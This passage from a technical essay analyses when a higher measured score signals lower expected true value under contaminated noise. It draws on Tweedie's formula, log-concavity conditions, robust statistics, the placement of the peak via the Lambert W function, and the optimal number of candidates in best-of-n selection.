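Research on financial markets reached the same result in a different way. *Uncertain precision and price reactions to information* (1996), by K. R. Subramanyam, models traders who see a company's announcement without knowing how precise it is. The announcement corresponds to the score, and the change in price reflects how far traders revise their estimate of the company's value. In earlier models, traders knew the precision, and prices moved in proportion to the surprise. Subramanyam's traders infer the precision from the size of the surprise. The larger the surprise, the less they react relative to its size, so a graph of price change against surprise is S-shaped.

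His traders assume that precision follows a gamma distribution with an upper limit. Precision can then be arbitrarily close to zero, so noise can be arbitrarily wide, and very large surprises barely move the price. In this respect the model resembles Neyman's log-normal example more than his example with two noise levels.

Hautsch, Hess and Müller (2008), in *Price Adjustment to News with Uncertain Precision*, extended the model and proved two results for any distribution of precision. The share of a surprise that traders believe always shrinks as the surprise grows. And the slope of their reaction, written in the notation used here, is

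m′(u) = E[b | u] − (u² / τ²) · Var(b | u)

where b is the share that traders would believe if they knew the precision. The formula for two normals is a special case, in which the variance of b is (b₀ − b₁)² · w · (1 − w). The general version shows what drives the decline for every normal scale mixture: expected value falls when the chooser's remaining uncertainty about the noise level, multiplied by the square of the score, outweighs the average trust.

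Hautsch and colleagues then looked for the S shape in the prices of US Treasury bond futures. They measured how prices moved in the two minutes after each of 161 monthly employment reports from 1991 to 2005. They defined the surprise in each report as the difference between the announced change in payrolls and analysts' median forecast. A curve with squared and cubed terms fitted significantly better than a straight line, and it was steep for small surprises and flatter for large ones.

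The flattening was strongest when past revisions suggested that the current figures were unreliable. In those months, a payroll figure 0.06 percentage points below the forecast raised bond prices by about 0.31 percent. A shortfall three times as large raised them by only 0.36 percent. The reaction showed some sign of shrinking for the largest negative surprises, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for flattening.

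The model fits less well when past revisions suggested that the figures were reliable. Prices then responded almost in a straight line, whereas the model implies a more pronounced S. Hautsch and colleagues reply that the sample probably contains no surprises large enough to reach the bend. This is plausible, since greater trust in the core moves the bend to higher scores, but traders who ignored the size of a surprise when judging its accuracy would have produced the same straight line. The test also concerns traders' beliefs, so it does not establish that the larger surprises were less accurate.

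### Evidence that is too unanimous

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the effect in evidence that accumulates from repeated tests, and they cite none of the work on markets. Their simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test looks for a trace element found in British clay and gives the wrong answer 30 percent of the time. But 1 percent of pots come from workshops that added the element during production, and these pots test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they were made.

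The number of positive results in a row corresponds to the score, and the workshop's additive to the gross error. The probability that the pot is British peaks at 95 percent after five positive results out of five, then falls to 90 percent after ten out of ten and 62 percent after twenty out of twenty. An ordinary British pot would pass all twenty tests less than once in a thousand times, while a contaminated pot would do so about 12 percent of the time. Passing all twenty therefore suggests contamination, and a contaminated pot is as likely to be Italian as British.

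Gunn and colleagues apply the same calculation to police line-ups. Based on published experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. In a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out for some reason, witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time regardless of guilt. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50 percent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

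These figures depend on the assumption that a single hidden failure affects every test or witness. If each witness attended a separately organised line-up, and bias affected each line-up independently, every additional identification would strengthen the case. The assumption suits a contaminated pot, since all the tests use the same clay. It suits line-ups less well, as Gunn and colleagues concede, because the police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others.

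Confidence in the pot's origin can also rise a second time. In the basic example, a contaminated pot's results contain no information about its origin, so confidence falls back to the prior probability of 50 percent. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the test can still partly distinguish British from Italian pots when they are contaminated, confidence falls for a while and then climbs toward certainty. Suppose contaminated pots test positive 90 percent of the time if British and 85 percent if Italian. The probability that the pot is British then peaks at 96 percent after six positive results, falls to 83 percent after 23, and is back above 90 percent after 40.

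## The exact condition for a higher score to be bad news

Each falling curve so far came from a particular kind of noise. If true values follow a normal distribution, a single formula gives the pointwise curve for any independent noise and shows exactly where it falls. The formula needs only the mean and spread of the true values and the density of the scores. An agency can estimate that density without learning any option's true value.

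### From the density of scores to expected value

Let φ be the density of N(0, τ²), the distribution of true values. An option with error X scores u only if its true value is u − X, so the density of scores is an average over the noise:

f(u) = E[φ(u − X)]

The slope of the normal density at v is −(v/τ²) · φ(v). Differentiating f therefore brings out a factor equal to the true value:

f′(u) = −(1/τ²) · E[(u − X) · φ(u − X)]

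By Bayes' rule, E[(u − X) · φ(u − X)] / f(u) is the average true value of the options that score u, which is m(u). Hence

m(u) = −τ² · f′(u) / f(u) = −τ² · (d/du) log f(u)

A nonzero prior mean is added to the right-hand side. The noise can have any distribution, including one with infinite variance. When the noise is normal, f is the density of N(0, s²), the slope of log f is −u/s², and the formula gives the familiar line u · τ²/s².

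Expected true value is high where scores quickly become rarer as the score increases. With τ = 1, an option's expected true value is 0.5 where the density of scores is falling at a rate of 50 percent per unit.

Statisticians know this result as Tweedie's formula, though they usually assume that the noise is normal and let the true values follow any distribution. In that version, E[V | U = u] = u + σ² · (d/du) log f(u). Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie. In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, Efron (2011) recommends it for correcting the largest of many estimates. In *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating*, Hansen and Tong (2026) point out that only one of the two components, the noise or the true value, has to be normal.

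### The curve falls where the density is log-convex

Differentiating again gives the slope of the curve:

m′(u) = −τ² · (d²/du²) log f(u)

As the score increases, expected true value falls exactly where log f is convex and rises where log f is concave. It peaks at an inflection point of log f.

A plot of log f shows this. For normal scores, the plot is an upside-down parabola, which gets steeper away from the centre. For contaminated scores, it follows a similar parabola at first but then flattens toward the gentler slope of the gross errors. Since m(u) is proportional to the plot's downward steepness, it falls while the plot flattens.

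Cunningham states the rule as "non-monotonicity if and only if the sum is log-convex". He notes that wherever the observed density of a sum is log-convex, the expected size of its normal component must fall as the sum rises. So a company with a long record of A/B tests could look for a log-convex stretch in the density of its results without knowing any test's true effect.

The company would first need grounds for treating true effects as normal, but Cunningham writes that analysts generally think treatment effects have fat tails. The rule can fail when neither component is normal. For example, if V and X both follow the standard Cauchy distribution, f is log-convex at every score above 2, but m(u) = u/2 by symmetry, so m never falls.

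### More uncertainty than before the measurement

The second derivative of log f also determines how uncertain an official should be about V after seeing the score:

Var(V | U = u) = τ² · [1 − m′(u)]

The variance was τ² before the measurement, so the curve falls exactly where seeing the score makes the official less certain of the true value.

Hansen and Tong work through an example with normal true values and Cauchy noise in *Exact Likelihood Inference and Robust Filtering for Gauss-Cauchy Convolution Models* (2026). With τ = 1 and standard Cauchy noise, a score of 0 cuts the variance of the true value from 1 to about 0.53. Expected true value peaks at 0.75 when the score is 2.46, where the variance is exactly 1 again. The variance reaches its maximum of 1.16 at a score of 3.66, where expected true value is falling fastest. At that score the official cannot tell whether the option is unusually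 good or the error unusually large. At extreme scores the error is the obvious explanation, and the variance returns to 1.

A higher score can lower the expected true value and still make a very good outcome more likely. In this example, as the score rises from 2.46 to 4, expected true value drops from 0.75 to 0.56, but the chance that V exceeds 3 rises from about 0.4 percent to 1.2 percent. Someone who needs one exceptional option and can tolerate many failures might still prefer the higher score.

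Because a variance cannot be negative, m′(u) is never greater than 1, so the expected error, u − m(u), never falls as the score rises. This rules out a second kind of bad news that Cunningham lists, where a higher sum lowers the expected size of the non-normal component. That would require log f to bend downward so sharply that the variance became negative.

### The threshold curve follows the hazard rate

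The threshold curve has an even simpler formula. It is the average of m over all scores above the bar, and m(u) · f(u) equals −τ² · f′(u), so the integral is immediate:

M(t) = [1 / P(U ≥ t)] · ∫ₜ^∞ m(u) · f(u) du = τ² · f(t) / P(U ≥ t)

The ratio h(t) = f(t) / P(U ≥ t) is the hazard rate of the score. In studies of mortality, the hazard rate at age t is the death rate among people who have survived to that age. Here it measures how many of the options that clear the bar only just clear it. With a prior mean other than 0,

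M(t) = prior mean + τ² · h(t)

If τ = 1 and about 5.5 percent of passing interventions score within 0.1 of the bar, the average true quality of passing interventions is about 0.55.

The threshold curve peaks where the hazard rate does. In the example with Cauchy noise, the peak is at a bar of about 1.3, where the options that pass are worth 0.55 on average. The pointwise curve keeps rising until 2.46. An agency that raised its bar from 1.3 to 2.46 would lower the average quality of what it approves, even though an intervention that scores exactly 2.46 has the highest expected quality.

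The hazard rate also gives the best-of-n curve. If the runner-up scored t, the ranking implies only that the winner scored at least t, so the winner's expected value is M(t). The winner's overall expected value is therefore τ² times the average hazard rate at the runner-up's score.

### Noise that rules out a fall

If the noise is normal, the pointwise curve cannot fall, whatever the distribution of true values. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, prove a general result that includes

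m′(u) = Var(V | U = u) / σ²

A slightly higher score shifts probability toward higher true values, and the mean moves further when those values are more spread out. Suppose that V is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then m(u) = tanh(u/σ²), which rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The curve is steepest at 0, where the official is least sure which value is correct, and almost flat at extreme scores, but it never falls.

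The guarantee extends to all log-concave noise. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls one signal more favourable than another if it improves the whole distribution of the unknown quantity for every prior that leaves any doubt about it. The distribution improves when the probability of exceeding any level never falls, and rises for at least one level. He proved that higher signals are always more favourable exactly when the signal has the strict monotone likelihood ratio property.

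When the signal is a true value plus independent noise with density g, the property concerns the ratio

g(u − v₂) / g(u − v₁), where v₂ > v₁

The ratio g(u − v₂)/g(u − v₁) compares how likely the score u is under a better value v₂ and a worse value v₁. Its logarithm has slope (log g)′(u − v₂) − (log g)′(u − v₁). Since u − v₂ < u − v₁, this slope is positive for every pair of values if (log g)′ is strictly decreasing, that is, if g is strictly log-concave. If log g is concave but has straight stretches, as with Laplace noise, a higher score may be no better news, but it is never worse.

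Milgrom also extended the result to ranges of signals. Under strictly log-concave noise, learning only that a score lies between 4 and 6 is better news than learning only that it lies between 3 and 5.

If the distribution of true values is log-concave, then by symmetry the expected error never falls as the score increases, but the expected true value can still fall. *On the posterior distribution of a location parameter* (Ma, 1999) studies both cases, using the term "strongly unimodal" for log-concave.

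### A two-point prior that reverses the ranking

Whenever the noise is not log-concave, some distribution of true values makes a higher score worse news. Milgrom proved this converse with a prior that allows only two values, and for additive noise the argument takes a few lines. If a continuous density g is not log-concave, there is an error x and a distance d such that

g(x)² < g(x − d) · g(x + d)

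Let V be 0 or d with equal probability. After a score of x, the odds that V = d are g(x − d) / g(x). After the higher score x + d, they are g(x) / g(x + d). By the inequality, the odds are lower after the higher score.

In one example, noise comes from N(0, 1) with probability 0.99 and from a normal distribution ten times as wide with probability 0.01, and an intervention is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The probability that it is worth 1 is 90 percent after a score of 4 but 59 percent after a score of 5.

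This converse does not mean every prior produces a fall. For normal true values, the condition applies to the density of the scores, which is a smoothed version of the noise density, and the smoothing can remove a log-convex stretch. With Neyman's noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 or 3 in equal shares, expected quality dips when true quality has a standard deviation of 1, but rises at every score when true quality has a standard deviation of 3.

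Milgrom starts with the noise and finds a prior for which a higher signal is worse news. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011) shows, conversely, that for any prior with upper and lower limits and at least two possible values, some noise makes a higher signal worse news.

*Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) gives a condition that holds for a much wider range of scores. Suppose that true values never exceed b and that the noise density is strictly log-convex for all errors above x₀. Then, among scores above b + x₀, a higher score is always worse news than a lower one. Such scores require an error above x₀ whatever the true value is, so as the score rises, the higher of any two possible values becomes less likely relative to the lower. The whole distribution of true values therefore shifts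 downward, whereas in the example with normal values and Cauchy noise, the chance of an exceptional value grew.

Heinsalu also shows that raising the bar can lower the average quality of the options that pass it, which Lagziel and Lehrer had found earlier. In the example, true quality is uniform between 0 and 1. The error is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability 2/3, and otherwise it is a gross error of 2. A bar of 2 admits only options with gross errors, and their average quality is the prior mean of 0.50. A bar of 1 also admits options with ordinary errors whose quality and error add up to at least 1. Those options have an average quality of 0.67, so the overall average rises to 0.58.

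Heinsalu cites research on tax evasion in which people in the lowest tenth of declared wealth had more total wealth than people in the next tenth. In that range, a higher declaration is a sign of lower true wealth. The data show that such reversals happen, but not that independent noise causes them. Taxpayers choose how much to hide, and Heinsalu notes that the wealthy are more likely to hide something.

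### Why mixing destroys log-concavity

Contaminated normal noise fails Milgrom's condition even though both of its components satisfy it. If a score comes from one of several components, and component i gives it the density fᵢ, then the curvature of log f is

(log f)″ = average of (log fᵢ)″ + variance of (log fᵢ)′

The average and the variance both weight each component by its probability given the score. When every component is log-concave, the average is negative or zero. But the variance is positive wherever the components have different slopes and more than one could plausibly have produced the score. If their slopes differ enough, the variance outweighs the average and the mixture is log-convex.

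For a narrow and a wide normal, the slopes of the log densities at a score u are −u/s² and −u/s₁². The gap between these slopes grows with the score, while the curvature of each log density stays the same. The growing gap causes the dip in expected true value.

Exponential distributions show the effect most clearly. The log density of an exponential is a straight line, so any mixture of exponentials with different rates is log-convex over its whole range.

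By contrast, the sum of independent log-concave errors is also log-concave. If every measurement contained both a narrow and a wide error of this kind, a higher score would never be bad news.

Cunningham says that log-concavity is a common way to characterise light tails. Every log-concave density has a light tail, but the contaminated normal has a light tail without being log-concave.

### Redescending functions in robust statistics

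Statisticians had studied falling curves of this kind for decades in a different problem, that of estimating the centre of a set of observations when some of them are gross errors. Suppose the observations are scattered around an unknown centre with density f. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value at which the pulls of all the observations balance, where an observation at distance x from the centre pulls with strength

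ψ(x) = −(d/dx) log f(x)

Statisticians call ψ the location score function, a use of "score" that has nothing to do with an option's score U. Comparing it with the formula for the pointwise curve gives

m(u) = τ² · ψ(u)

An official revising an estimate of V after seeing a score uses the same function, up to a constant, as a statistician deciding how much an outlier should move an estimated centre.

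In robust statistics, the usual choices of ψ have one of three shapes:

| Method | Pull of an observation at distance x | Shape of the matching curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average | x | Straight line |
| Huber | x up to a limit c, then c | Rise to a plateau |
| Tukey | x · (1 − x²/c²)² up to a limit c, then 0 | Rise and fall |

A function that returns to zero for large x is called redescending. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, show that when the gross errors all lie on one side, each one pulls Huber's estimate with strength c, so the estimate stays off-centre however many observations there are. Tukey's method, which is redescending, ignores outliers that are far enough away and, if there are not too many of them, finds the right centre in large samples. With the usual setting of c = 4.685, the pull in Tukey's method is strongest at a distance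 of about 2.1 and disappears at 4.685.

With a normal prior, no noise distribution produces exactly Tukey's curve. If m(u) were zero at every score above some limit, f would be constant above that limit, so its total probability would be infinite. Expected true value can approach the prior mean, but it cannot equal the prior mean at every score above some limit.

A robust statistician picks ψ because it behaves well, whereas the chooser's curve follows from the distributions of value and noise. Engineers have used this link since 1975, when Masreliez published a method for tracking targets from radar readings that contain occasional wild errors. The method treats the error in the target's predicted position as normal and corrects the prediction by that error's variance times ψ. Hansen and Tong apply the same approach with noise that combines a normal and a Cauchy error. When they used it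 to track the volatility of a fund of technology shares, it did better on their measure of predictive fit than versions based on normal errors, Student's t or Huber's function. This result comes from a single series, but it suggests that letting the correction shrink for the largest surprises can help in practice.

### Exponential tails mark the border

Huber's function comes from the worst-case contamination mentioned earlier, which has exponential tails. For a core of N(0, 1), the log density of this noise is a parabola out to a distance k from zero and a straight line with slope −k beyond that. The straight line begins sooner when there is more contamination, at k = 1.95 for ε = 1 percent, 1.40 for 5 percent and 0.86 for 20 percent.

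Huber's noise is contaminated by construction, but it is log-concave, so a higher score is never bad news. Hansen and Tong show that, with a normal prior, the expected true value m(u) is τ² times the average of −(log g)′ over the errors that could have produced the score. For Huber's noise, −(log g)′ never exceeds k, so m(u) levels off at τ²k. With τ = 1 and 5 percent contamination, no score can raise an option's expected true value above 1.40.

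With purely normal noise, −(log g)′ grows in proportion to the error, and expected true value keeps rising as the score increases. If the noise has the stretched exponential or power-law tails described earlier, −(log g)′ shrinks toward zero for large errors, and expected true value falls back toward the prior mean.

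## Where the peak falls and how it moves with the mixture weight

An official who knows how often gross errors occur can calculate the score at which expected true value is highest. A single formula gives this score when the noise has a normal core and a very wide contaminating component. As gross errors become rarer, the peak moves to a higher score, but slowly. In the health agency's example, making them ten times rarer moves the peak by only about one unit. Except where a source is named, the formulas and figures below are calculated directly from the model.

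### A formula for the peak

Suppose the contaminating component is so wide that its density is nearly constant near the peak, at some value c. For instance, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 has a density of about 0.01 anywhere near its centre. An error this wide swamps the true value, so the expected true value of an option with a gross error is close to the prior mean of 0. With core noise it is u · τ²/s², and w(u) is again the probability of core noise, so

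m(u) = w(u) · u · τ²/s²

The odds of a gross error are

odds(u) = A · exp(u² / 2s²), where A = ε · c · s · √(2π) / (1 − ε)

A small increase in the score has two effects on m(u). It raises u at a proportional rate of 1/u, and it lowers w(u) at a proportional rate of (u/s²) · [1 − w(u)]. The peak, u*, is where these rates are equal:

1 − w(u*) = s² / u*²

The left-hand side is the probability of a gross error at the peak. It corresponds to odds of s² / (u*² − s²), which must equal A · exp(u*² / 2s²). Writing y for (u*²/s² − 1)/2 turns this equation into

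y · e^y = e^(−1/2) / (2A)

Elementary functions cannot solve this for y, but the Lambert W function can. Corless, Gonnet and colleagues (1993), in *On the Lambert W Function*, define it as the inverse of w · e^w, so W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. For example, W(e) = 1 because 1 · e¹ = e. When x is positive there is exactly one real solution, and it grows with x, slightly more slowly than the logarithm does when x is large. The peak is therefore at

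u* = s · √(1 + 2W(e^(−1/2) / (2A)))

and its height is

m(u*) = (τ²/s²) · (u* − s²/u*)

When τ = σ = 1, c = 0.01 and ε = 1 percent, A is 0.000358, the argument of W is 847, and W(847) is 5.11. The expected true value peaks at 2.16, when the selected score is √2 · √11.22, or 4.74.

Expected true value starts to fall at a score of 4.74, where the probability of a gross error is only 9 percent. At a score of 5.74, that probability is 57 percent and expected true value has fallen to 1.22. The odds of a gross error grow about fourteenfold between the two scores.

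### Rarer gross errors

The table gives the peak for two kinds of contamination, with τ = σ = 1. In the columns marked "1 and 3", the core noise has a standard deviation of 1, the gross errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3, and the figures come from the exact curve for two normals. In the columns marked "flat", the contaminating density is 0.01 and the figures come from the formula.

| Share of gross errors (ε) | Peak score, 1 and 3 | Height | Chance of gross error | Peak score, flat | Height | Chance of gross error |
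|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | 1.25 | 31% | 3.84 | 1.66 | 14% |
| 1% | 4.37 | 1.89 | 17% | 4.74 | 2.16 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5.32 | 2.42 | 11% | 5.51 | 2.57 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 6.17 | 2.88 | 8% | 6.21 | 2.94 | 5% |

Each row has ten times fewer gross errors than the row above it, yet the peak moves by only 0.7 to 1.05 units. The steps also get smaller. To leading order, the flat formula reduces to

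u* ≈ s · √(2 ln(1/ε))

which gives 4.29 for ε = 1 percent. The square root and the logarithm both slow the growth. To move the peak to a score of 10 with flat contamination, gross errors would have to be as rare as one in 125 billion.

The peak moves so little because the core's density falls very quickly at high scores. Between scores of 4.74 and 5.51, the density of scores with core noise falls by a factor of about seven. Making gross errors ten times rarer therefore raises the score at which they become a plausible explanation by less than one unit.

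For two normals, the contaminating density also falls as the score rises, so the peak eventually moves a little faster. The leading-order formula becomes √(2 ln(1/ε) / k), where k = 1/s² − 1/s₁² as before. With noise of 1 and 3 and ε = 1 percent, this gives 4.80, well above the exact 4.37, so the formula is a guide to how fast the peak moves as ε shrinks but does not locate it accurately.

Reducing ordinary noise can help more than making gross errors rarer. With flat contamination at 1 percent, halving the standard deviation of the core noise raises the peak expected true value from 2.16 to 2.79, while making gross errors ten times rarer raises it only to 2.57. Halving the core noise also moves the peak from a score of 4.74 to 3.81, because ordinary scores spread over a narrower range and gross errors stand out at lower scores. An agency with precise trials should therefore start to suspect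 gross errors at lower scores than one with imprecise trials.

### Wider gross errors

In the flat formula, the peak's position depends on ε and c almost entirely through their product, which measures how often gross errors land near the peak. Making gross errors ten times wider divides c by ten, so it moves the peak about as far as making them ten times rarer. If all gross errors pushed scores upward, c would double at high scores, and with ε = 1 percent the peak would move from 4.74 to 4.49.

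The formula applies only when the contaminating component is very wide. The next table uses the exact curve for two normals, with ε = 1 percent and a core standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the score at which expected true value returns to the height of the first peak.

| Standard deviation of gross errors | Peak score | Height of peak | Height of trough | Score that regains the peak height |
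|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.10 | 2.18 | 1.57 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 4.37 | 1.89 | 0.73 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 4.18 | 1.83 | 0.28 | 47 |
| 10 | 4.29 | 1.90 | 0.08 | 192 |
| 30 | 4.64 | 2.11 | 0.01 | 1,900 |

Widening the gross errors always deepens the trough here, but the peak moves to a lower score as their standard deviation grows from 2 to 5. A component only twice as wide as the core resembles it, so the odds of a gross error rise slowly with the score, and even a score that contains one carries some information about true value. Once the component is about five times as wide as the core, widening it further mainly spreads the gross errors over a larger range. Fewer of them land near ordinary scores, so the peak moves back to a higher score.

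If c is the component's density at its centre, the flat formula gives 4.23 at a standard deviation of 10, which is nearly right. At a standard deviation of 3 it gives 3.78, which is too low by more than half a unit.

### The whole curve when one error in a hundred is gross

With noise of 1 and 3 and ε = 1 percent, expected true value rises, dips and rises again:

| Score | Chance of a gross error | Expected true value |
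|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3% | 1.47 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.84 |
| 4.37 | 17% | 1.89 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.70 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.94 |
| 6.95 | 99% | 0.73 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 1.00 |
| 18.9 | nearly 100% | 1.89 |

Up to a score of 3, the curve is almost the same as u/2, the straight line for noise without contamination. It then flattens and turns down, with most of the fall between scores of 5 and 6. At the trough, near a score of 6.95, an option has the same expected true value as one that scores about 1.5.

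Beyond the trough, the curve follows the line u/10 and returns to its earlier peak height at a score of 18.9. Only about one option in 80 billion scores that high, so no agency would see the curve return to its peak. When half of Neyman's trials were noisy, expected quality regained its peak at a score of 6.4, which several of the 2,000 trials would exceed. Whether the second rise matters in practice therefore depends heavily on ε. Rarer gross errors raise the first peak, so the line u/10 reaches that height at a higher score, and they also leave fewer options at extreme scores.

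### The threshold curve peaks at a lower bar

An agency that approves every option scoring above a threshold should set that threshold below u*. The earlier argument for this assumed that m keeps falling after its peak. When the noise is a mixture of two normals, m eventually rises above that peak, so the argument needs another step.

M rises where it exceeds m and falls where m exceeds it, so at a peak of M the two are equal and m is crossing M from below. M is level there, so m must be rising. With two normals, m rises only before its peak at u* and after its trough. After the trough m never falls again, so the average value above any bar exceeds the value at the bar, and M is still rising. Any peak of M must therefore lie before u*.

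The threshold curve equals τ² times the hazard rate of the score, which makes its peak easy to compute. For noise of 1 and 3:

| Share of gross errors (ε) | Best bar | Average true value above it | Share of options that pass | Peak score of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.53 | 1.11 | 1 in 18 | 3.32 |
| 1% | 3.66 | 1.74 | 1 in 165 | 4.37 |
| 0.1% | 4.69 | 2.28 | 1 in 1,900 | 5.32 |

At ε = 1 percent, raising the approval threshold from 3.66 to 4.37 would lower the average true value of approved options from 1.74 to 1.56, even though an option that scores exactly 4.37 has a higher expected true value than one with any other attainable score.

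The two peaks move apart when gross errors are very wide. With a contaminating standard deviation of 40 and ε still at 1 percent, m peaks at a score of 4.74, but the best bar is 2.79, and the options that pass it have an average true value of 1.39. An option that scores exactly 4.74 has an expected true value of 2.16, but raising the bar to 4.74 would lower the average to 0.23, because more than nine in ten of the options that pass would contain a gross error.

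The spread of the gross errors affects the two curves differently. The pointwise curve depends on how many gross errors land near a particular score, and fewer do as the errors spread out. The threshold curve depends on how many land anywhere above the bar, and that share approaches half of all gross errors as the spread grows. When gross errors are enormous, an official who judges one result at a time can therefore trust higher scores, but an agency that uses a bar cannot.

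The threshold curve can also be almost flat where m has a clear dip. When half the trials are three times as noisy, m falls from 0.64 to 0.52, but raising the threshold from 2 to 3.5 lowers the average quality of approved interventions only from 0.61 to 0.58.

### How many candidates to compare

Someone who generates n candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one controls n but not the winning score. Suppose gross errors are equally likely to push a score up or down, and are so large that any upward one beats every ordinary score. A downward gross error effectively removes its candidate. If any candidates have upward gross errors, one of them wins, and its expected true value is about 0.

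Each candidate has an upward gross error with probability ε/2, so all n candidates escape one with probability (1 − ε/2)^n. In that case the winner is the best of the ordinary candidates. Let Eₙ be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The ordinary scores have standard deviation s, so their maximum averages about s · Eₙ, of which the share τ²/s² is true value. The winner's expected true value is therefore approximately

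(τ²/s) · Eₙ · (1 − ε/2)^n

The factor Eₙ grows with n, while the other factor shrinks. Another candidate is worth adding as long as it increases Eₙ by a proportion greater than ε/2.

For large n, Eₙ grows roughly like √(2 ln n), as a proof in *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) shows along with its correction terms. The proportional growth of √(2 ln n) is 1/(2n ln n) per candidate. Setting this equal to ε/2 gives a simple rule:

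n · ln n ≈ 1/ε

This equation also has a solution in terms of the Lambert function, ln n = W(1/ε). For ε = 1 percent, W(100) is 3.39, so the rule gives n ≈ 30.

The rule stops somewhat too early because √(2 ln n) is a poor approximation for small n. At n = 30 it gives 2.61, but the exact expected maximum is 2.04, according to the table for every n up to 200 in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The true maximum is also still growing proportionally faster than the approximation. With the exact values, the best n is 38. The 38th candidate raises Eₙ by 0.0108, just above the 0.0107 needed to offset the added risk of a gross error. The 39th raises it by 0.0105, which is less than the 0.0108 needed.

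For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is usable up to 100 million draws. The next table uses exact values up to n = 200 and this approximation above that, with τ = σ = 1 and ε = 1 percent.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of no upward gross error | Value of winner without contamination | Value of winner with contamination |
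|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 86% | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 38 | 83% | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 61% | 1.77 | 1.07 |
| 200 | 37% | 1.94 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.29 | 0.02 |

The top of the curve is broad. Stopping at 30 candidates, as the simple rule suggests, loses less than 1 percent of the maximum expected true value, and any number from 20 to 60 gives at least 1.19. But with 1,000 candidates, an upward gross error is almost certain, and the winner is barely better than a candidate picked at random.

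The best n responds much more strongly to ε than the peak score does:

| Share of gross errors (ε) | n from the simple rule | Best n | Value of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 30 | 38 | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 190 | about 234 | 1.76 |

When gross errors become ten times rarer between the last two rows, the best n grows about sixfold, but the peak of m moves by less than one unit. Both results reflect how slowly the maximum of normal draws grows with the number of draws. A sixfold increase in the number of candidates also raises the top ordinary score by less than one unit.

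If every gross error pushes the score upward, the chance that a candidate's score is inflated by one doubles from ε/2 to ε. At ε = 1 percent, the best n drops from 38 to 23 and the winner's value from 1.25 to 1.08. This one-sided case could be closer to the truth for a language model that generates answers to score well with an automatic grader, if the grader mostly errs by overrating bad answers.

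### Narrower gross errors and other tails

The rule depends on gross errors always winning. With ordinary noise of 1, gross-error noise of 3 and ε = 1 percent, many upward gross errors are too small to beat the best ordinary score. When one does win, the candidate's expected true value is still a tenth of its score. By numerical integration, the best n is a little above 200, where the winner's expected true value is about 1.67. The decline after that is also gentler, to about 1.43 with 1,000 candidates and 0.85 with 10,000, which is close to the lowest point. With 100,000 candidates the value is back to about 1.0, because the best-of-n curve also has a second rise.

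Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that the best-of-n curve never has more turning points than the pointwise curve, m. If m has a single peak, a chooser can therefore stop at the first n where another candidate does not help, without missing a higher peak later. This guarantee fails for a mixture of two normals because m turns twice. After the dip, the best-of-n curve would eventually rise above its earlier maximum, though at ε = 1 percent this would take an impractically large number of candidates.

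With probability (1 − ε)^n, no candidate has a gross error, and the chooser picks the same winner as without contamination. If true values have upper and lower limits, the expected loss from contamination is therefore at most their range times 1 − (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 1 percent and n = 5, that is 4.9 percent of the range, whatever form the gross errors take. The largest number of candidates that keeps this bound below a fixed small loss is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the share of gross errors doubles it. The best n grows a little more slowly than 1/ε as ε falls, because each further candidate also adds less to the expected maximum.

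The same paper gives a rough rule that if a fraction q of candidates score above the peak of m, the best-of-n curve should peak near n = 1/q. Gui and colleagues tested this with noise from Student's t distribution and true values of 0 or 1, each equally likely. For 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the rule gives about 4, 11 and 26 candidates. The exact optimal numbers are 5, 11 and 22 to 24, and they hardly change when the noise is three times as wide. In this setting, the shape of the tail determines where the peak falls, and the width of the noise mainly affects its height.

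The rule is much less accurate for contaminated normal noise. With gross errors 40 times as wide as the core and ε = 1 percent, about one option in 200 scores above the peak of m, yet the best n is only about 40. With noise widths of 1 and 3, the fraction is one in 550 and the best n is a little above 200. The best n is smaller than the rule predicts because the top score among n candidates varies a good deal between batches. When m falls steeply after its peak, a batch whose top score overshoots the peak loses far more than one that undershoots by the same amount. For Student's t noise, m declines gradually after its peak, so overshooting does little harm.

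The best bar is a better guide to the best n than the peak of m is, because the winner's expected value depends on the threshold curve at the runner-up's score. In the two mixtures just described, one option in 35 and one in 165 score above the best bar, and these figures are much closer to the best n in each case than the corresponding figures for the peak of m.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses the same growth of normal maxima to estimate where accuracy starts to fall for answers that are simply right or wrong.

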